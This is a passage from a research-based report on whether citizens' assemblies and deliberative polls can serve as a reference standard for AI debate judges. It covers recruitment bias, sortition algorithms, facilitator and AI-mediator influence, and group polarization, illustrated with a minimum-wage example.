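| UK Citizens' Assembly on Brexit | 23% (1,155 of 5,000) |
| An assembly in Georgia | 44% |

Organizers differ in what they count as an acceptance. In the Brexit case, 2,742 people were interested in principle, and counting all of them would make the rate 55%. Weekend-long events, including many deliberative polls, often attract a larger share of the people they invite. In a 2020 OECD report, Chwalisz names commitment from public decision makers as a key reason for high response rates. Researchers who only want to check an AI system can't offer that commitment, so they should probably expect a rate near the bottom of the table.

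A low acceptance rate can make a panel unrepresentative if people's reasons for refusing are related to their opinions. Spada and Peixoto cite a 2017 study by Vincent Jacquet, which found that people refused because they were focused on their private lives, doubted their political competence, disliked public meetings, had scheduling conflicts, felt alienated from politics, or expected the panel to have no effect. Several of these reasons could correlate with opinions about the minimum wage. A hotel cleaner who works weekends, for example, has both a scheduling conflict and a stake in the answer.

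### Who is missing

In the Climate Assembly UK data, Flanigan and colleagues estimated that highly educated, older, urban, male and non-white people were more likely to volunteer. Quotas can correct for traits like these. Political attitudes are harder, as Paulis, Pilet and colleagues (2024), in *Fair Enough?*, show with figures from Luxembourg's 2022 climate assembly. Its members matched the population exactly on the share who held only Luxembourgish citizenship, but differed in other ways:

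| | Assembly members | Population |
|---|---|---|
| Have a master's degree | 40% | 30% |
| Have at most upper secondary education | 36% | 46% |
| Find politics very interesting | 43% | 24% |
| Are satisfied with the government | 80% | 60% |
| Put the environment before jobs and the economy | 77% | 49% at most |

The last row matters most for a reference standard because it concerns the kind of trade-off the assembly met to discuss. An assembly on the minimum wage with a similar imbalance would start with far too many people on one side.

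Participants may also differ from the wider population in personality. *Representative Personalities?* (Bechtold, Gangl and colleagues, 2024) studied nine one-day assemblies in Austria, whose organizers had sent 14,999 invitations. Participants believed more strongly than other Austrians that they control what happens in their lives. Organizers seldom know this about anyone in advance, so they can't easily set a quota for it.

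Both studies compare participants with the general population, not with the people who declined. When about 96% of people decline, the people who declined are nearly the same group as the general population. But the people who answer population surveys are also volunteers, so the true differences may be larger than these figures suggest.

### Why balancing age and sex may not help

Suppose half the population supports a $15 minimum wage, and organizers invite 5,000 supporters and 5,000 opponents without knowing who is who. If 6% of supporters and 4% of opponents accept, 300 supporters and 200 opponents volunteer, a split of 60 to 40. Sending ten times as many invitations would produce ten times as many volunteers but the same split.

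The organizers then make sure that half the panel is under 50 and half is women. If opinion on the minimum wage is unrelated to age or sex, 60% of the volunteers in every age and sex group support the increase, so any mixture of these groups will also be about 60% in favour.

Balancing can help if a trait predicts opinion, but even then it may not help much. Say 70% of people under 50 support the increase, compared with 30% of older people, and the two age groups are equally large. The result depends on why supporters volunteer more often:

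| Situation | Volunteers in favour | Panel in favour after balancing age |
|---|---|---|
| Age doesn't predict opinion; 6% of supporters and 4% of opponents accept | 60% | 60% |
| Age predicts opinion; 6% of supporters and 4% of opponents accept at every age | 60% | 58.5% |
| Age predicts opinion; 7.5% of younger and 2.5% of older people accept, whatever their opinion | 60% | 50% |

Balancing solves the problem only in the last case, where supporters volunteer more often only because they are younger. In the middle case, supporters volunteer more often than opponents of the same age, and an age quota can't change that. Organizers who know only the volunteers' ages can't tell how much of the imbalance in opinion their quotas have removed.

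### Drawing the panel

Quotas also conflict with giving every volunteer the same chance of selection. Suppose 80 graduates and 20 non-graduates volunteer for ten places, in a country where half of adults have degrees. With equal chances, the panel would have eight graduates on average. To select five of each, organizers must give each graduate a 6.25% chance and each non-graduate a 25% chance.

It is hard to find a panel that satisfies six or seven sets of quotas, and older software concentrated on finding one. The Sortition Foundation, a British organization that recruits assemblies, used an algorithm now known as LEGACY, which picked members one at a time from the volunteers who seemed unlikely to cause a broken quota later. Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021), in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies*, found that this gave some volunteers almost no chance of being picked,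 mainly those with several overrepresented traits. Of the ten assemblies they examined, the one with the most volunteers had 1,727 for 110 places, so the average chance was 6.4%, but the lowest chance was 0.03% or less.

Their alternative, LEXIMIN, selects whole panels:

1. Start with a short list of panels that satisfy every quota.
2. Assign each panel a probability, so that the volunteer with the lowest chance of a seat has as high a chance as possible. Then do the same for the second lowest, and so on.
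3. Look for another valid panel that would make the chances more equal. Add it to the list and repeat the second step until no further panel would help.
4. Draw one panel at random, using these probabilities.

In the same assembly, LEXIMIN raised the lowest chance of selection to 2.6%. Organizers can also convert the probabilities into 1,000 numbered panels and draw one in public. A volunteer who appears on 47 of them can check that she has a 4.7% chance of being selected.

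LEXIMIN raises the lowest chances of being selected without limiting the highest. According to *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024), this is why people can manipulate it. Someone who falsely claims a rare combination of traits might be almost certain to get a seat. A later algorithm, GOLDILOCKS, tries to avoid both very low and very high chances.

A more important weakness of LEXIMIN here is that it chooses from only a few of the possible panels, and all of them may be unbalanced on a trait without a quota. In *Maximally Random Sortition*, De Azevedo and Gölz (2026) tested this with data from 86 real lotteries. They removed one set of quotas at a time, such as those for age, and calculated how likely each algorithm was to pick a panel that met them anyway. In many cases LEXIMIN had no chance of doing so.

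De Azevedo and Gölz propose giving every valid panel the same probability. Organizers could do this by drawing panels at random until one meets the quotas, but that would take far too long, so their algorithm, MAXENTROPY, uses mathematical shortcuts to get the same result. MAXENTROPY was more likely to satisfy the missing quotas, but less fair to individual volunteers. On the lotteries that all the algorithms could handle, the least likely volunteer's chance of selection averaged 3.4%, compared with 8.0% under LEXIMIN. A slower version aims to give volunteers the same chances as LEXIMIN while spreading the lottery over many more panels, but it could handle only 48 of the 86 lotteries.

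A study of the minimum wage usually sets no quota for opinion about the minimum wage. If the volunteers split 60 to 40 on the issue and none of the quotas relates to that opinion, a panel drawn by MAXENTROPY will also split about 60 to 40. A good selection algorithm avoids adding a new imbalance, but it can't correct an existing one without a quota related to it.

### Who drops out

Months can pass between the lottery and the first meeting. *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (Assos, Baharav and colleagues, 2025) examined dropout in 25 assemblies in the United States and Canada. Members were more likely to drop out if they were young, had little schooling, lived in less settled housing, or were Indigenous or from a racial minority. These groups probably include many low-wage workers, so a panel on the minimum wage could lose the people a change in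 the wage would affect most.

Organizers have to choose alternates before they know which members will drop out. Assos and colleagues use data from past assemblies to estimate each member's chance of dropping out, and simulate many possible sets of dropouts. They pick the alternates who would come closest, on average, to restoring the quotas. In tests on real data, this preserved representation better than the usual methods and needed fewer alternates. But an alternate can match a missing member on every quota and still have a different opinion.

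### When the judges are a different group

Studies of AI debate often hire judges online, while assemblies recruit members by lottery. Involve's *3. Representative*, a guide to recruiting assembly members, calls the lottery the gold standard but also lists recruiting from the volunteer panels that polling companies keep for surveys. People who regularly do paid tasks online may differ in age, income and politics from people who give up a weekend for a civic event.

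Suppose 60% of paid online judges favour $15 after a debate, and 48% of a civic sample favour it after a weekend of deliberation. If 59% of the judges and 50% of the civic sample favoured it beforehand, most of the 12-point gap was there from the start and is not evidence that the debate misled the judges. Even with identical starting opinions, the two groups might react differently to the same argument.

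Researchers can separate these explanations with a third group, drawn from the civic sample, that judges the debate:

| Group | In favour of $15 |
|---|---|
| Online workers, after a debate | 60% |
| Civic sample, after a debate | 53% |
| Civic sample, after deliberating | 48% |

In this example, seven points of the gap come from who answered and five from the procedure. A developer who plans to keep using online workers should care about both. They would need different judges to reduce the first part, and a better debate or more time to reduce the second.

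Researchers should recruit both civic groups from one sampling frame, a single list of people to invite. They should tell everyone that the task could take half an hour or a whole weekend, ask them to agree to either, and then assign them at random. This makes the two groups comparable. However, people who could spare half an hour but not a weekend will stay out of both groups, so the judges will be as unrepresentative as the deliberators. More people will drop out of the weekend than out of the debate. Researchers should still ask the dropouts for a final rating, because otherwise the groups may no longer match.

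### Getting closer to the population

Organizers can set quotas for opinions as well as demographics. Climate Assembly UK asked volunteers how concerned they were about climate change and used their answers as one of its selection criteria. In the population, 5.1% were "not at all concerned", equivalent to about six of the 110 places. But only four of the 1,715 volunteers gave that answer, and three of them got places. The organizers partly made up for this by choosing more people who were "not very concerned".

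Even with a quota, organizers can only choose from people who volunteered. The opponents who volunteer may not resemble those who stay at home, who may be less interested in politics or less willing to listen to the other side. Once people know that opinions affect selection, they may misreport theirs to get a place.

Few panels set quotas on political views, though *Citizen-informed scenarios to shape energy demand reduction strategies* (2026) describes a Manchester panel on energy use that did. Such quotas might make people more willing to accept that a panel represents them. *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies* (2026) reports surveys in which people in the UK chose which of two hypothetical members would represent them better. For an assembly on general topics, shared politics mattered far more than age, sex, education or any other trait tested. For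 a panel on the minimum wage, the most useful quota would be on the 0-to-10 rating itself, with targets from a separate survey of the population.

Paying participants more could bring in people who would otherwise lose a day's wages. Spada and Peixoto caution that nobody knows how well this works or what new biases it might create. They note that even compulsory jury service in the United States tends to produce juries that are whiter, older and more educated than the population. A cheaper option is to reword the invitation letter. In the Austrian experiment, Bechtold and colleagues found that more people applied when the letter stressed the value of their personal perspective rather than their ideas for solutions. This wording also attracted participants who were closer to the population in how much control they felt they had over their lives.

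Weighting corrects the figures afterwards by counting some people's answers more than others'. In the 60–40 example, each supporter would count as 50/60, or about 0.83 of a person, and each opponent as 50/40, or 1.25. Suppose that after deliberating, 10 of the 60 supporters decide to oppose the increase and 4 of the 40 opponents decide to support it. The raw result is 54% in favour, but the weighted result is about 47%, so weighting changes which side has the majority.

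Flanigan and colleagues apply the same idea earlier, when drawing the panel. They make each volunteer's chance of selection proportional to 1/q, where q is that person's probability of accepting an invitation. In the example, supporters would get a weight of 1/0.06 and opponents 1/0.04, which restores an even split. Organizers don't observe q, so the researchers estimated it by comparing the volunteers' age, education and other traits with those in a general population survey. To correct an imbalance of opinion, organizers would need a population survey that also asked about the minimum wage.

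Later weighting works better for a deliberative poll, where each person gives a private rating, than for an assembly. Spada and Peixoto point out that members of an assembly expect their votes to count equally. Counting some people's final ratings more heavily also can't change which arguments the group heard. If supporters outnumbered opponents 60 to 40 in the discussions, everyone probably heard more arguments for the increase.

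To find out whether such corrections are necessary, organizers can survey the people who decline. The invitation could ask everyone to rate the $15 proposal and return the form even if they can't come. This would reveal a difference like the one between 6% and 4%, but only among people who reply, and it wouldn't show how deliberation would have changed the decliners' minds. The Brussels study surveyed 336 volunteers who didn't get a place. Because such people were also willing to deliberate, they would make a good control group but can't represent decliners.

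### If the target is each judge's own view

A developer who wants to know what each judge would endorse on reflection might argue that representativeness hardly matters. If 40 judges supply all the verdicts and all 40 go through the two-week reflection protocol, they have no wider group to represent. Each judge is compared only with herself, so it makes no difference whether the 40 resemble the country.

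That reply fails if only some of the judges agree to reflect. Suppose 20% of all judges enjoy studying politics, and 30% of them change their verdict after two weeks, compared with 10% of the rest. Overall, 14% of judges would change their verdict. If the enthusiasts make up 80% of the volunteers, the study will report 26%, and quick verdicts will look much less reliable than they are.

It also fails if people deliberate in groups, because each person's conclusion depends partly on who else is there. A judge might oppose the increase after a weekend with several restaurant owners but support it after a weekend with several hotel cleaners.

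Even when the reply succeeds, it applies only to the judges, and a system trained on their verdicts will answer questions for people who never judged a debate. All 40 judges might stand by their verdicts after reflection and favour $15 by 24 to 16, even if the country as a whole would divide evenly after the same reflection.

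## Preparing the materials and facilitating the discussion

Organizers can unintentionally steer even a representative sample toward a misleading result. Suppose two universities recruit similar random samples to spend a weekend discussing a $15 minimum wage. One event opens with an economist who expects job losses, the other with home-care workers who describe living on $9 an hour. Both events give each side equal time. If final support is 45% at the first and 58% at the second, nobody can say which figure the quick verdicts should match.

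### How organizers can steer a result

The choice of options can decide the result before deliberation starts, for example if organizers leave out a $12 minimum wage that most people would prefer. The people who choose the options may also have different priorities from the people who will deliberate. *Deliberative Democracy and the Resource Curse* (Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues, 2020) describes a deliberative poll on how Tanzania should manage a large natural gas discovery. Experts and political leaders helped draft its six broad questions. When the researchers later surveyed 124 members of the country's policy elite, the elite's opinions differed significantly from ordinary citizens' on five of eight questions. In the United States, a similar group of experts and leaders might ask how high the minimum wage should be, when low-paid workers care more about whether employers pay the current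 one.

A briefing can be accurate in every sentence and still mislead, for instance by giving four pages to employers' costs and half a page to rent. In the Tanzanian poll, people who only watched the briefing video learned more about natural gas, but their policy views did not measurably change. People who watched it and then spent two days in discussions with each other and experts changed their views on several questions. For example, their support for paying gas revenue directly to households fell by about 0.29 standard deviations. A briefing alone may therefore have little effect on people's views. But the video could still have influenced the discussions, since every group had watched the same one.

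In *Internal dynamics at work*, a review of research on citizens' assemblies, Lindell (2023) notes that experts can sway participants through charisma and communication skills as well as evidence. Lindell also reports a concern that question-and-answer sessions can turn into debates in which the best arguer wins. An assembly that worked like this would share the main weakness of the AI debates it was supposed to check. One remedy is to have small groups discuss the issue before and after they hear the experts.

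The order of topics may matter too. People who spend Saturday morning on job losses might judge everything they hear afterwards by its effect on jobs.

The choice of who speaks may also shift a group's opinion. Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, analysed 6,232 statements from an online deliberation with 38 American colleges. Groups whose members spoke more in favour of a proposal tended to move towards it, especially when the speakers gave reasons, and members who had stayed silent on the topic moved in the same direction. The study did not vary who spoke, so it can't establish that the statements caused the shifts. If they did, a facilitator who keeps calling on the two restaurant owners in a group could change the group's opinion without expressing any view about wages.

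### Advisory boards

Organizers of deliberative polls usually ask an advisory board of people who disagree with one another to review the briefing. A board for a poll on the minimum wage might include a restaurant association, a union and economists from both sides. Each side has a reason to object to claims that unfairly help the other, so the final briefing should be one they can all accept. AI debate also relies on opponents to expose each other's errors.

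Boards have a similar weakness, because opposing advocates have no reason to raise a point that neither side cares about. The restaurant association and the union, for example, might both overlook people who are out of work. Advocates may also settle a dispute by deleting the disputed fact, even if participants need it.

There is little direct evidence that boards prevent bias. Sandefur and colleagues did not test whether a different group of experts would have chosen questions that led to different results, and Lindell finds surprisingly little research on the role of experts in citizen deliberation. Asking participants whether the materials were balanced helps only a little, because they can't tell that an argument is missing if they have never heard it.

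Organizers could test a board's review directly by giving half the groups the original draft and the other half the revised version. If opinions move the same way in both sets of groups, either the draft was already fair or the board missed what was wrong with it.

### Facilitators who take sides

Spada and Vreeland (2013), in *Who Moderates the Moderators?*, ran an experiment with 107 students in a politics course at Yale. The students did not know they were in an experiment, and their votes set the actual course requirements. They met in 24 groups of four to six and spent 15 minutes discussing whether to write three short papers or one short paper and one long one. A graduate student moderated each group, reading from a script that the researchers assigned at random.

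Neutral moderators only introduced the choice and closed the discussion. The other moderators made statements at the start, halfway through and at the end, and nodded or shook their heads as students spoke. Those assigned to support the long paper said that three papers require three ideas, and that a long paper lets students master a topic before the exam. Those assigned to support short papers said that two good three-page papers might take less time than one eight-page paper.

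With a neutral moderator, 17% of 41 students voted for the long paper. With a moderator who argued for it, about 38% of 32 students did, which is six or seven more people than at the neutral group's rate. With a moderator who argued for short papers, 3% of 34 students did. The groups then discussed exams, and the researchers assigned scripts again. With neutral moderators, 94% of 49 students preferred a midterm and a final to one cumulative exam, compared with 74% of 27 students whose moderators argued for the cumulative exam.

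The experiment can't separate the effect of the moderators' arguments from the effect of their authority. A fellow student making the same points might have swayed the group just as much. Each script went to a whole group, and students in a group influence one another, so the evidence comes more from 24 groups than from 107 people. Spada and Vreeland did not adjust their margins of error for this because they thought random assignment made it unnecessary. However, the moderators said the script paralysed them, and a facilitator who could improvise might have had more influence.

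Two larger studies reached different conclusions. *The Role of Leaders in Democratic Deliberations* (Humphreys, Masters and Sandbu, 2006) examined a national discussion of economic priorities in São Tomé and Príncipe, in which some randomly assigned leaders ran more than one group. According to Spada and Vreeland, differences between leaders accounted for over a third of the variation in outcomes, and opinions moved towards the leaders' views. The researchers recorded those views a week after the discussions, so the groups could have influenced the leaders instead, though Spada and Vreeland consider this unlikely.

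In Tanzania, Sandefur and colleagues tried to keep facilitators from influencing participants' views. They told facilitators to stay mostly passive and keep their opinions to themselves, and they did not ask the groups to reach agreement. To measure any remaining influence, they assigned facilitators to groups at random and asked for the facilitators' own views beforehand. Participants whose facilitator was one standard deviation more in favour of a policy ended up only 0.02 standard deviations more in favour of it, with a margin of error of about 0.05. The opinions of facilitators who behave this way probably have little effect on participants.

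Spada and Vreeland also describe two earlier experiments. Fulwider randomly assigned groups to deliberate with or without a moderator, and found that people in the moderated groups were more likely to change their minds. The moderators may have drawn out useful arguments, or people may have felt they were supposed to change. Farrar and colleagues compared active moderators with passive ones, none of whom expressed an opinion, and found no robust difference in participants' policy views.

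Even a neutral rule about speaking turns can affect the result. Some of the Yale groups had to let everyone speak once before anyone spoke twice. In the first discussion, support for the less popular option was 17 percentage points higher under this rule, but the rule made no detectable difference in the second.

### Stanford's automated moderator

Software can apply such rules in the same way to every group. On the Stanford Online Deliberation Platform, which Goyal and colleagues describe, 5 to 12 people meet by video and join a visible queue to speak for up to 45 seconds at a time. The group works through an agenda of three to six items, votes on when to move on, and then drafts and ranks questions for a panel of experts. The software also prompts people who have been quiet and intervenes when someone is uncivil.

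Every group has the same moderator, so differences between groups can't come from differences between facilitators. But the platform also presents the organizers' initial pros and cons for each proposal, so any slant in that list reaches every group. Each turn lasts 45 seconds, which may not be long enough to explain what losing a job did to a family, and even at that length ten people need seven and a half minutes to speak once each.

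Goyal and colleagues cite a 2023 study that found online deliberation can match face-to-face events in participants' satisfaction and how equally they share speaking turns. In the 2021 climate deliberation, which used the platform for 104 small groups, participants rated the platform at least as highly as people at other events had rated human moderators. Neither result shows that people would have reached the same opinions face to face. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning participants in one poll to an online or in-person version.

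### AI mediators and facilitators

Other AI systems add their own text to the discussion. In 2024, Tessler and colleagues published a test of the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Participants write their opinions, one language model drafts possible group statements, and a second model predicts which statements people will endorse. Participants then criticize the chosen statement, and the system revises it. More than 56% of participants preferred the AI's statements, according to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026). Another review, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), reports that the system outperformed human mediators and that groups were less divided afterwards. The first statements reflected majority and minority views in proportion to their size, but the revised ones tended to give minorities too much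 weight.

Volpe, one of the critics discussed in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, argues that optimizing for consensus may conflict with deliberation, and that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should aim at consensus. Palomo Hernández argues that the choice of what to optimize, the training data and the method of combining opinions each assume a particular view of what deliberation is for. Oleart and Palomo Hernández object that treating disagreement as a technical problem takes the politics out of it.

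Volpe's objection matters most for a reference standard. A system that searches for statements people will endorse may find wording that wins approval without helping anyone think, just as a debater may find whatever persuades a hurried judge. A group statement is also hard to compare with quick verdicts. Five people could all endorse "Congress should raise the minimum wage gradually and allow for local conditions" but rate the $15 proposal anywhere from 2 to 9, so researchers who use such a mediator would still need private ratings.

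An AI facilitator can change a result without making people agree more. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 225 groups of three discuss how to divide real donations among charities. Each group had three five-minute discussions: one with an AI facilitator that summarized, one with one that mostly asked probing questions, and one with no facilitator. Neither facilitator significantly increased agreement, perhaps because the groups already agreed so much. But the average share for one charity, the Global Fund for Women, was 5.5 percentage points lower with the questioning facilitator than with none, and 3.8 points lower with the summarizing one.

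The transcripts suggest that facilitators sometimes repeated an unusual proposal, which made it seem more legitimate or gave other participants a number to start from. In a discussion of the minimum wage, an AI summary that mentions one participant's suggestion of $20 could make $15 look moderate. Parisi and colleagues treat this part of their analysis as exploratory, so the exact figures are uncertain.

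Participants still preferred having a facilitator, often because they thought it made the discussion more inclusive. But they shared turns no more equally with one, and groups sent slightly fewer messages (14 per discussion instead of 15). In a companion study, where the facilitators had simpler instructions, two of the three AI models wrote roughly five times as many words as the three people combined. Participants' satisfaction is therefore poor evidence that a facilitator is fair or unobtrusive.

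A facilitator that intervenes less may annoy people less. *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026) compares an AI facilitator designed by experts with one that developed its approach through training, in about 450 sessions each. The trained version used 29% fewer words, and participants described it as patient and neutral. They commonly complained that the expert-designed one paid attention to only one or two people. Groups rated their own productivity almost the same with either facilitator.

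### When AI shapes the reference standard

AI assistance can also weaken deliberation as a check on an AI debate. If an AI system writes the briefing, mediates the groups or answers participants' questions at home, the deliberators may hear the same arguments as the judges. Suppose a model's training data contains a lot about job losses but little about regional living costs, and the model leaves living costs out of both the debate and the briefing. Judges and deliberators could then agree because neither group considered living costs. Using another company's model for the briefing would probably reduce this overlap but not remove it, since models learn from much of the same text.

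Having AI ask participants neutral questions before a discussion seems less risky than some other uses. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) had 1,173 Americans discuss a policy, such as work requirements for Medicaid, in groups of three. Beforehand, some spent seven minutes with an AI system that asked neutral questions about their views, some answered similar questions in writing, and the rest watched an unrelated video. Before the discussion, 30% of those who used the AI had changed their rating of the policy, compared with 23% of those who wrote answers and 17% of those who watched the video. By the end, opinions in all three conditions had moved by about the same amount and in the same direction.

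The AI conversations made some of the change happen earlier but did not increase the total. Organizers who first survey people after such a conversation would therefore miss part of the change. The discussions that followed the conversations also scored higher for quality. The same AI model conducted the conversations and scored the discussions, so its scores could have favoured its own style. The researchers did, however, compare its scores with another model's and with human judgments of 108 messages.

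Li and colleagues designed the system to be neutral, and they caution that their results don't apply to ordinary chatbots, which companies build to answer questions. A participant who asks a chatbot at home whether $15 is too high may get a conclusion along with the arguments for it. She may then look for reasons to agree, as the participants in Recchia and colleagues' experiment did.

It is safest for people, rather than AI, to do any work that introduces arguments into the discussion. Whoever writes the briefing should not have read the AI debates, and human experts should answer participants' questions. Software can manage the speaking queue and make transcripts. Organizers can't stop participants from consulting a chatbot between sessions, but they can ask afterwards who did so and what they learned. If organizers need AI facilitators to save money, they should run some randomly chosen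 groups without them and compare the results.

Researchers should also list the considerations raised in the debates and those raised in the deliberation. Some overlap is fine, because a good argument should appear in both. But if the deliberators heard only considerations that the debaters had raised, the comparison is a weak test of whether the debates covered what matters.

### Testing for steering

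To measure facilitators' influence, organizers can assign them to groups at random and have each lead at least two. With only one group each, researchers can't tell a facilitator's influence from that of a persuasive participant. The variation in how much people's ratings change then has three parts: variation between facilitators (σ²<sub>F</sub>), between groups with the same facilitator (σ²<sub>G</sub>), and between people in the same group (σ²<sub>P</sub>). The facilitators' share is

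σ²<sub>F</sub> / (σ²<sub>F</sub> + σ²<sub>G</sub> + σ²<sub>P</sub>).

Suppose these parts are 0.4, 0.3 and 8.3 for the minimum wage. Facilitators account for only about 4% of the variation, but their standard deviation is the square root of 0.4, or 0.63, so it would not be unusual for a facilitator to move a whole group by more than half a point on the 0-to-10 scale.

An influence of this size is easy to miss. If 20 facilitators each lead two groups of 13 people, the average shifts in a facilitator's two groups would correlate at about 0.3. With only 20 pairs, chance can produce correlations of up to 0.44. A poll the size of America in One Room, with about 40 groups, could therefore show no significant effect even if facilitators mattered this much.

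Organizers can test more sensitively whether groups move towards their facilitators' views if they ask facilitators for those views in advance, as Sandefur and colleagues did. This test would not detect a habit that all the facilitators share, such as encouraging compromise. To detect that, organizers would have to run some groups without a facilitator or with automated moderation.

To detect a slant in the briefing, organizers need two versions of it, because comparing facilitators can't reveal a slant in materials that every group reads. Two teams could write the versions independently, and the advisory board could approve both before organizers assign them to groups at random. Organizers can test the effect of topic or speaker order in the same way.

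With 250 people reading each version, chance alone could produce a gap of about nine percentage points. Suppose 57% favour $15 after reading one version and 42% after reading the other. Opinion after deliberation would then seem to depend on which apparently fair document people received, and researchers should report both figures as well as the average. If 50% of judges favoured $15 after the AI debate, the comparison could not show whether the debate had misled them.

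## Checking whether the discussion distorted opinions

Even with a fair briefing and a neutral facilitator, participants can distort one another's opinions. Suppose eight people who mildly favour a $15 minimum wage discuss it for a weekend, and all end up strongly in favour. They may have learned good reasons for the increase, or they may have persuaded one another without good reasons. An organizer can't tell which from the final ratings alone.

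### Why groups move further the way they lean

Psychologists call this tendency group polarization, and they have two main explanations for it.

The first is that the group hears a one-sided pool of arguments. Say each of the eight people knows four arguments for the increase and one against, all different from everyone else's. If they share them all, each person hears 28 new arguments for the increase and seven new ones against. Even someone who weighs them all fairly will probably end up more in favour, because the mix of arguments depends on who is in the group.

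The second is social comparison. People judge their own position against other people's, and they want to be thought well of. A participant who considers her 7 out of 10 strong support may move up to keep pace when she learns that everyone else is at 8 or 9, even if nobody offers an argument.

Organizers need separate remedies for a lopsided pool of arguments and for the pressure to fit in, because fixing one doesn't fix the other. Balanced materials and opposing experts supply the missing arguments, and private ratings relieve some of the pressure.

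Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie ran a well-known test, which they described in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007). They recruited 63 people from two cities in Colorado, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs, and formed ten groups, each from a single city. The groups discussed a treaty on global warming, affirmative action, and civil unions for same-sex couples, and tried to reach a decision on each. Participants rated the proposals anonymously from 1 (strongly against) to 10 (strongly in favour) before and after. These are the averages:

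| Issue | Boulder | Colorado Springs | Gap between the cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global warming treaty | 9.19 → 9.44 | 5.13 → 2.97 | 4.06 → 6.47 |
| Affirmative action | 5.81 → 6.38 | 2.84 → 1.61 | 2.97 → 4.77 |
| Civil unions | 9.22 → 9.69 | 2.48 → 2.19 | 6.74 → 7.50 |

All six averages moved further in the direction they already leaned. The largest shift was in Colorado Springs, where people began almost neutral on the treaty and ended clearly against it. Opinions within groups also became more similar. The ratings were anonymous, so anonymity alone evidently doesn't prevent polarization.

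If a deliberative poll worked like this, its results would be a poor reference standard, because the deliberated opinion on the minimum wage would be an exaggerated version of what each small group thought on arrival.

### What happens in deliberative polls

Luskin, Sood and colleagues (2022), in *Deliberative Distortions?*, looked for this problem in 21 deliberative polls, with 5,736 participants in 372 small groups. Each group discussed several issues, which gave the researchers 2,601 pairs of a group and an issue. They put all opinions on a scale from 0 to 1 and measured three possible distortions in each pair:

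| Distortion | What the researchers measured | Average | Share of pairs where it occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homogenization | How far the spread of opinions (the standard deviation) shrank | 0.013 | 59.5% |
| Polarization | How far the group's average moved towards the extreme it started nearer to | −0.022 | 45.4% |
| Domination | How far the group's average moved towards the initial view of its male, better-educated or richer members | −0.015 to 0.008 | 44.7% to 48.5% |

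On the 0-to-10 scale for the minimum wage, the polarization figure would mean that an average group moved about a fifth of a point towards the middle. Individual participants changed their ratings more than this, by the equivalent of two points on average. Richer and better-educated members drew the others towards them, but they moved slightly further themselves.

Luskin and colleagues reason that social pressure would push groups in predictable directions. Seeing no such pattern, they conclude that participants were probably weighing the arguments on their merits. The figures seem to rule out a strong, regular distortion, but not irregular ones. If a persuasive restaurant owner pulls one group down by two points and a persuasive cleaner pulls another up by two, the average shift is zero. Such pulls largely cancel out in a poll with 40 groups, but not in a citizens' assembly, which is in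 effect one group.

Polarization is also not always a distortion. Luskin and colleagues compare people's opinions with the ones they would hold after unlimited information and thought. Some people are near the middle only because they have never considered the question. If a group moves from 6 to 8 after learning how low-paid workers live, it may be getting closer to the opinion its members would hold after thinking it through. Other people start too far from the middle because they hear only from those who agree with them, so moving toward it would be an improvement. The researchers expect these two corrections to roughly balance, which is another reason averages near zero don't worry them.

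### Why the two studies disagree

The Colorado groups were like-minded by design, while deliberative polls recruit a random sample and assign people to groups at random. Polls also provide balanced briefings and experts who disagree. Luskin and colleagues add that participants don't have to reach a joint decision, and that organizers discourage them from announcing which policy they support. A participant can say that a $15 minimum wage would close restaurants in her town, but there is no show of hands on whether to adopt it. The others hear her reason but don't learn exactly where she stands, so they have less to conform to.

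Citizens' assemblies lack some of these protections. *How Deliberation Happens* (Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues, 2024) cites a study of British Columbia's assembly, which reports that members felt pressure towards the end to join a consensus to have more influence on the referendum. This may help explain why 95% voted for a system that a fifth of them had not preferred the day before.

A critic who cites Colorado and a defender who cites the 21 polls can both be right, because they are describing different settings. The settings differ in several ways, so comparing them can't show which difference matters most. Facilitators may explain part of the difference in results. Thompson and colleagues mention an experiment by Strandberg and Berg in which facilitation prevented polarization.

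The wider literature is just as divided. According to Goyal and colleagues, a 2023 review of 80 papers by Caluwaerts and colleagues found that deliberation increased polarization in roughly half of them and reduced it in the other half. Researchers also define polarization differently, and one paper lists nine definitions. Some researchers measure how spread out opinions are, while others measure the distance between two parties. By the second definition, America in One Room reduced polarization on most of its divisive proposals. An organizer will learn more from studies with a similar design and the same definition of polarization than from the overall split.

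Mixed groups can also be lopsided. Suppose half of a poll's sample favours the $15 minimum wage and organizers randomly form 40 groups of 13. By chance, about four groups will have at least ten members on the same side. If more supporters volunteer and the sample is split 60 to 40, lopsided groups will be more common and most of them will lean towards support.

Organizers could test this by balancing 30 of the groups by initial opinion and filling the other ten with like-minded people, five groups on each side. All 40 would have the same briefing, experts and rules. If the like-minded groups still moved apart, it would show that good materials can't make up for missing opponents, and the organizers would leave those ten groups out of the reference standard.

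### How much people change without deliberating

A group's average can stay the same while its members trade places. To measure this, Goyal and colleagues used Kendall's rank correlation, written τ (tau), which compares the order of people's ratings before and after. Take every possible pair of participants. If Ana rated a proposal higher than Ben did the first time and again the second time, the pair kept its order. If Ben is now higher, the pair reversed. Then

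τ = (share of pairs that kept their order) − (share that reversed).

If everyone moves up by two points, τ is 1 because their order hasn't changed. If the second ratings are unrelated to the first, about half the pairs reverse and τ is close to 0.

The researchers applied this check to two large online deliberative polls, both run with Meta. The 2022 poll had 71 questions about bullying and safety in virtual reality, and the 2023 poll had 44 about generative AI. In both, a control group answered the same surveys without a briefing or a discussion.

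| | 2022, deliberated | 2022, control | 2023, deliberated | 2023, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 6,342 | 6,101 | 1,529 | 1,094 |
| Median τ | 0.248 | 0.296 | 0.327 | 0.385 |
| Pairs that reversed, calculated from τ | 37.6% | 35.2% | 33.7% | 30.8% |
| Questions on which disagreement rose | 39% | 3% | 9% | 2% |

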